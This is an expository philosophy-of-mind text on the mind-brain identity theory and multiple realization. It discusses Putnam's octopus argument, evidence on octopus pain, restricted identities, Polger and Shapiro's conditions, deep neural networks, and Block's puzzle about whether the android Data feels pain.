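Robert McCauley and William Bechtel think the debate gets the order of inquiry wrong. According to Eronen, they hold that scientists propose identities at the beginning, to find out where they lead, rather than after all the correlations have been established. They call their view heuristic identity theory, and they judge an identity by the research it produces.

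Leibniz's law makes an identity claim useful, because each discovery about the experience suggests something to check in the neural state, and vice versa. The delay between C-fibre firing and burning pain, for example, is compatible with a mere correlation, but someone who claims that the two are identical has to look further along the pathway. A researcher who supposes that burning pain is neural state M will also ask whether M fades with the pain, and whether a drug that dulls the pain without removing it changes M to the same degree.

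McCauley and Bechtel apply this to consciousness and think neuroscientists are wrong to describe their findings as correlations that need explaining. Eronen's argument against Hill and McLaughlin therefore doesn't apply to them. But he asks which new tests an identity between a feeling and a neural state would suggest, beyond those that anyone looking for a correlate would run.

The questions about fading and drugs are partly an answer, but a dualist who believed in strict laws could ask them too, since she would expect M and the pain to change together just as closely. If the research succeeded, she and the identity theorist would both have better reason to think that M was the right neural mechanism, but they would still disagree about whether M was the pain.

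## How far an identity claim extends to animals and machines

The claim that burning pain is the activity of mechanism M applies only to human beings. Smart's slogan that sensations are brain processes is not restricted to humans, and many other animals seem to have sensations. If pain itself is one kind of brain state, then a dog, a crow and an octopus must all be in that state whenever they are in pain. Putnam's objection to the identity theory starts from this implication.

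### Putnam's bet on the octopus

Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, a reprint of his 1967 paper, described what an identity theorist has to find. It is a physical-chemical state that a creature's brain is in when, and only when, the creature is in pain. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses must all be capable of this state, and so must any creature on another planet that can feel pain. No creature that is incapable of pain may be capable of it. His argument then runs:

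1. If pain is one kind of brain state, every creature in pain is in that kind of state.
2. Octopuses feel pain.
3. An octopus's brain is probably never in the same kind of state as the brain of a human being in pain.
4. So pain is probably not one kind of brain state.

Lines 2 and 3 together describe multiple realization, in which one kind of mental state occurs in systems with different kinds of physical states. Some philosophers rely only on its possibility, which they call multiple realizability. If identities are necessary, as Kripke argued, one possible creature with pain and no M would refute "pain is M". But we would need a reason to think the creature is possible and not just imaginable, and Kripke's argument faced the same difficulty.

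Putnam's objection rested on what was empirically likely. He pointed out that octopuses and mammals evolved eyes with almost the same structure from different kinds of cells, so evolution might also have arrived at the same physical state for pain everywhere. He called this "an ambitious hypothesis". It is more ambitious still if, as Putnam assumed, an identity theorist has to say the same about every psychological state, because a single state that differed physically between species, such as hunger, would then refute the theory. This argument works against Armstrong's version of the theory but not against Place's, which covers only experiences, so only the feeling of hunger could be a counterexample to it.

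An identity theorist could define a single state as "either M or whatever octopuses have". Putnam said nobody has to take this seriously. Joining two unrelated things with "or", as in "either a violin or a puddle", does not create a kind that a science could study.

Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. Such states can be described by a table that lists every combination of internal state and sensory input, and gives the probabilities of the next state and of the creature's behaviour. For example, a creature in state A that burns its foot might have a 90 per cent chance of entering state B and pulling the foot away. The table doesn't specify what A and B are made of, so creatures with very different bodies could share it. Putnam suggested that a creature capable of pain needs sensors for damage, preferences that rank their signals as very bad, and an ability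 to learn. He noted that even a body with an immaterial soul could fit such a table.

Putnam also argued that similar behaviour is better evidence of similar functional organization than of similar chemistry. This is true, but partly because of how we use words like "thirsty". He says we wouldn't call an animal thirsty unless it tried to drink and then stopped. Animals that pass this test must be organized alike in some rough way, but it doesn't follow that they feel alike.

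### Evidence about octopuses

Putnam took it as certain that octopuses feel pain. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* is more cautious and uses criteria from Lynne Sneddon and colleagues. If an animal is in pain, its nerves, body and behaviour should respond to the harm, and it should protect itself afterwards. Its motivation should also change, so that it avoids the place where it was hurt, takes a painkiller, or gives something up to get one.

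Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, discuss an experiment in which the biologist Robyn Crook injected acetic acid into octopuses' arms. The animals later avoided the chamber they associated with the injection. Octopuses given the local anaesthetic lidocaine after the acid came to prefer the chamber where they had received the lidocaine. A reflex would not explain a preference that appears later, in a different situation. Sinmez and colleagues also cite a caution from Schnell and colleagues that the experiment lacked a control.

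Older experiments looked for the part of the brain involved. According to *Designing Brains for Pain*, a blinded octopus can learn, by touch with a single arm, to accept an object that is followed by a sardine and reject one that is followed by a mild electric shock. After researchers removed the upper part of the brain, above the gullet, octopuses kept accepting the object that was followed by a shock. Perhaps the shocks no longer hurt, or perhaps each shock hurt as much as before but the animal couldn't learn from it.

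The octopus's nervous system evolved independently of ours, and its arms do much of the processing. Octopuses have no cerebral cortex, so if M is a pattern of activity in certain parts of the human cortex, no octopus has M. Octopus and human nervous systems are more alike in their chemistry. Sinmez and colleagues report that at least 30 systems of neuropeptides, small molecules that nerve cells use as signals, go back to the common ancestor of the two large groups of animals to which octopuses and humans belong. So whether an octopus and a person could be in the same kind of brain state depends partly on whether we compare circuits or molecules.

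Putnam would win his bet if researchers established that octopuses feel pain and then found no kind of neural activity that humans and octopuses both have in pain and lack otherwise. He would lose it if they found one such kind in every animal that feels pain. Both outcomes require a way of telling that an octopus is in pain, and one reason to think that another animal feels pain is that its nervous system is like ours. The less an octopus's brain resembles a human brain, the stronger line 3 of his argument becomes and the weaker this reason for line 2. The case for line 2 then has to rely more on behaviour, and Sinmez and colleagues warn that behaviour alone doesn't establish feeling, since artificial systems can learn and adapt too.

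### Identities restricted to a species

David Lewis replied to Putnam in 1969 that an identity can hold within a limited domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes his comparison with a lottery. "There is only one winning number", "the winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" seem inconsistent, but all three can be true if the draw is weekly and 03 won this week and 61 last week. In the same way, pain could be one physical state in human beings and another in octopuses.

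Later philosophers found a similar pattern in physics. The temperature of a gas is the average kinetic energy of its molecules. In a solid, where molecules can only vibrate in place, temperature is a different average, and a vacuum can have a temperature with no molecules at all. Physicists don't conclude that temperature is non-physical. Jaegwon Kim therefore defended "local" reductions of the form "if a creature has structure S, it is in pain when and only when it is in physical state P". He thought S would probably be narrower than a species.

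Lewis can say that M and O are both pain because both fill the causal role of pain, the role from which he and Armstrong had argued for the identity theory. Someone who thinks of pain as a way of feeling can't give this answer. If hurting is a single property identical to both M and O, then M is identical to O, which the restriction was supposed to avoid. She has to say either that an octopus's pain feels different from ours or that the likeness between them is something other than M or O. The first option is reasonable for a very specific kind of pain but harder to accept for pain in general, since an octopus that didn't hurt at all wouldn't be in pain.

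A restricted identity may also have to become very narrow. Terence Horgan suggested that one mental state might have different neural realizations even in a single person at a single moment. Another part of the brain may also take over a function after brain damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people usually perform worse afterward, so it isn't obvious that the function is the same. Kim and John Bickle add that neuroscientists could hardly learn about human vision from macaques if the same mental states had radically different neural bases across species. This is good evidence about monkeys and people, but it may not extend to octopuses, which are much more distant relatives.

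### Coarse minds and fine brains

Bechtel and Mundale's complaint about mismatched sorting applies to Putnam. He counts octopus hunger and human hunger as one state because the two animals behave in loosely similar ways, but he counts any physical-chemical difference between their brains as a difference in kind. If he sorted both hunger and brains finely, octopus hunger and human hunger would probably be two states, and if he sorted both coarsely, there might be only one brain state.

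Putnam's own example of eyes shows how much depends on how finely we classify structures and functions. Mark Couch notes that octopus and primate eyes have different light-sensitive pigments, retinas and ways of focusing. They also respond to different stimuli and at different speeds. At this level of detail, both their structures and their functions differ.

Bickle looks for common kinds at the level of molecules. Turning short-term memories into long-term ones involves the same chain of chemical signals in fruit flies, sea slugs and mice. Sea slugs are molluscs, like octopuses, so this is the sort of evidence that could prove Putnam's prediction wrong. But it concerns memory rather than pain, and Kenneth Aizawa objects that the proteins in the chain vary between species. This variation matters only if it changes how the chain works, so his objection too is partly about how finely we classify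 physical states.

McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, find a mistake in another of Bechtel and Mundale's arguments. As McGrath and Russin reconstruct it, multiple realization would make neuroscience irrelevant to psychology, but neuroscience has been relevant, so there is no multiple realization. They reject the first premise. People can play chess with plastic pieces or with coconuts on a beach, so a pawn is not any particular physical thing. But a spectator who didn't know the rules could still learn from noticing that eight pieces on a board have the same shape. Similarly, we could learn about pain from the human brain even if octopuses realized pain differently. This criticism doesn't affect the complaint about grain, which doesn't depend on whether neuroscience is useful.

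### Shapiro and Polger's conditions

Choosing the same grain for minds and brains doesn't tell us which physical differences matter. Lawrence Shapiro approached this with corkscrews. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design remove corks in the same way, so the difference in metal doesn't amount to multiple realization. A waiter's corkscrew, with a single lever, and a winged corkscrew, with two, do it in different ways. Polger and Shapiro (2017), in *Bird Brains*, state four conditions for two things to be multiple realizers of one kind, which come to this:

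1. One way of classifying things puts them in the same kind.
2. Another way of classifying puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that separate them in the second classification are among those that place them together in the first.
4. The differences between them in the second classification are distinct from the individual differences that the first already recognizes within the kind.

The two corkscrew designs satisfy the third condition because their different levers, not their metals, enable them to remove corks.

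In an experiment on developing ferrets, researchers redirected signals from the eyes to the auditory cortex instead of the visual cortex. The ferrets could still see to some extent. If a psychologist classifies both rewired and normal ferrets as seeing, the first condition holds. The second seems to hold as well, because an anatomist distinguishes the auditory cortex from the visual cortex. One can also argue for the third, because a rewired ferret uses its auditory cortex to see. But rewired ferrets were significantly worse than normal ones at telling visual stimuli apart. Shapiro concluded that the differences between the brains explain only the differences in how the animals see, so the fourth condition fails. If someone replies that poor sight is a different kind of state from good sight, the first condition fails instead.

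A better case would be a ferret that saw as well as any other but with tissue that worked differently. Polger and Shapiro accept some cases, including the camera eye and the compound eye of an insect, but think they are rarer than philosophers suppose. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* accepts their conditions but argues that living things provide plenty of cases. Mazviita Chirimuuta worries that the fourth condition excludes too much. Organisms often maintain a function when its mechanism changes, and biologists find this interesting even if performance suffers a little.

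Shapiro also presents Putnam's supporters with a dilemma. If two realizers share most of the properties that matter for the function, they aren't really different realizers. If they share hardly any, few interesting laws will be true of both, so we have little reason to put them in one kind. For example, "All mousetraps catch mice" is true but not very informative. Pain may be less vulnerable to this objection. If octopuses and rats both learn to prefer a place where an anaesthetic worked, and do so only after an injury, that generalization is informative whatever their brains are like.

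We can't yet tell whether octopus pain meets the conditions, because nobody has described the mechanism of either octopus or human pain in enough detail to check the third and fourth. A biologist can classify the two together because both make an animal protect a wound and avoid danger, but it is much less certain whether they also belong together as feelings.

### Computers and neural networks

Putnam's idea came partly from computers. The same word processor can run on very different machines, so if thinking is computing, it seems obvious that very different machines could think. Polger and Shapiro (2023), in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, deny that this is obvious. A stomach is not a computer, even though a scientist can describe digestion as a function from undigested to digested food. Even if the brain computes, calling computation "abstract" is ambiguous. A program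 considered as a mathematical object is abstract because it has no physical properties. A description of a brain can be abstract only in the sense that it leaves out details, as a physicist's description of a ball rolling down a slope does, and leaving out details doesn't show that anything else could do what the brain does.

Some philosophers, including Gualtiero Piccinini, define computation as a process that could run in many materials. This makes computations multiply realizable by definition, but anyone who says the brain computes in this sense has assumed what Putnam needed to show.

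McGrath and Russin think that recent technology has made his case more concrete. A deep neural network is a program with many layers of simple connected units, which learns by adjusting the strength of the connections. Such networks recognize objects and handle language, and some of them predict human neural responses well. Bechtel and Mundale had argued that neuroscientists identify brain areas partly by function, so that animals with physically different brains can share a brain state. McGrath and Russin ask what happens if an identity theorist extends this to networks:

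1. Suppose that a network has executive function, the ability to plan and control one's own behaviour, which in people goes with activity in the prefrontal cortex.
2. To identify executive function with a brain state, one has to say that the network has a "prefrontal cortex" too.
3. The network has no anatomy in common with a brain, so this "prefrontal cortex" can be defined only by what it does.
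4. Anything that did the same would then count as a prefrontal cortex, whether it was made of cells or of silicon.
5. So the "brain state" has become the kind of functional state that Putnam proposed.

They call this a "pyrrhic" victory for the identity theory, and it would be. But an identity theorist can reject the second step by keeping "brain state" for brains and denying that the network has the same psychological state. She could also use Shapiro's dilemma. Designers of vision networks drew on the layered organization of the brain's visual system. If that shared organization explains why both can recognize objects, the network may be closer to an aluminium corkscrew than to one with a different lever.

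McGrath and Russin acknowledge that it would take more detailed work to show that a particular network is another realization of a human capacity. Their examples are also capacities, such as recognizing objects, rather than experiences. These examples count against an identity theory that covers all of psychology, but a network would be a counterexample to Place's narrower theory only if it felt something.

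### Block's harder problem

How could anybody find out whether it did? Block, in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, considers Commander Data, an android in the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. Block supposes that Data's inner states have all the causes and effects that common sense attributes to ours. A state like pain follows damage and makes Data moan, for instance. But Data's states have a completely different physical basis, which resembles ours only in ways that ours also resembles a toaster's. Block's argument is roughly this:

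1. We have no reason to think that such a being is impossible.
2. That Data functions as we do is a reason to think that Data is conscious, but further discoveries could cancel it.
3. That Data is built differently doesn't by itself give us adequate grounds to think that Data is not conscious.
4. We have no idea what would give us adequate grounds for either belief.

To support the second line, Block imagines finding that pain's role in some other being is played by a process that, in us, regulates a gland without our feeling anything. We would then have less reason to think the being was in pain, even though it behaved exactly as we do. Critics object that like effects have like causes, so if feelings cause our moans, they should cause Data's too. Block answers with two computers that perform the same computations, one using electricity and the other using fluid in pipes. The fluid makes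 the second computer work, but nobody should infer from the shared computations that the first contains fluid too.

Studying human consciousness more closely might not tell us whether the android Data is conscious. People's judgements of brightness follow a power law, in which judged brightness is proportional to the light's energy raised to a fixed exponent. If the exponent were one half, a light would need four times the energy to look twice as bright. Suppose Data's judgements follow a different rule. The power law might be a law of consciousness, in which case Data may not be conscious, or it might hold only for human brains. To find out which, we would already need to know whether Data is conscious.

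A physicalist who decides that Data does feel pain has to say what Data's pain and ours have in common. One option is the property of having either M or Data's electronic state. Block thinks we could have no good reason to believe that pain is this property. Water freezes by forming a lattice of molecules, while molten glass hardens without one. Scientists treat these as two processes because describing them as one process with an "or" in it would explain nothing extra. The other option is to identify pain with the common-sense role itself. But if psychologists discovered that pain makes sounds seem higher, the role wouldn't explain this effect, because the effect isn't part of common sense. It would be odd for pain's familiar and unfamiliar effects to have different sorts of explanation.

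Block leaves open whether Data feels anything. He finds both answers hard to justify, but he has no evidence that either is false. He says that real animals such as octopuses raise a more complicated version of the same problem, because they differ from us in function as well as construction.

Brian McLaughlin replies that we rely on physical likeness more than Block allows. We believe that babies feel things although they function very differently from adults, and we would be much less confident that a robot that behaved just like a baby felt anything. On this view, behaviour is evidence of feeling mainly because it is evidence of a body like ours, so learning that Data has circuits cancels the evidence from his behaviour. Block agrees that likeness of material matters but denies that it is all that matters. The examples favour McLaughlin in the case of a baby or a very ill person, who is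 made of the same material as a healthy adult but functions differently. They don't show that something made of a different material can't feel.

Papineau and Hartry Field suggest there may be no fact to find. If explorers on another planet found a plant-like thing containing a material partly like wood, they might simply have to decide whether to call it "wood". Block replies that we could settle how to use the word "conscious" and still wonder whether Data's state feels the way ours does. An identity theorist could answer that this further question only seems to make sense because of the intuition of dualism.

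The three theories give different answers about Data's pain:

| View | Does Data feel pain? |
|---|---|
| Type identity: pain is M in every creature | No, because Data has no M, however Data behaves. |
| Restricted identity: human pain is M | This identity leaves it open. Data could have a different kind of pain. |
| Functionalism: pain is a functional state | Yes, if the common-sense role is enough. If the role includes finer details, perhaps not. |

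Lewis, who held a version of the restricted view, thought that whether an alien is conscious depends on which population it belongs to, and that there may be no definite answer if it belongs to none. A one-off android could be such a case. For functionalists, whether a machine qualifies depends on how much detail the role includes. If the role includes every effect that pain has on a human body, functionalism excludes Data almost as firmly as type identity does.

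Researchers can't choose between "human pain is M" and "pain is M in every creature" by experimenting on humans, because both claims imply that people have M when, and only when, they are in pain. Researchers would need a creature without M and a reason to trust their judgement about whether it is in pain.
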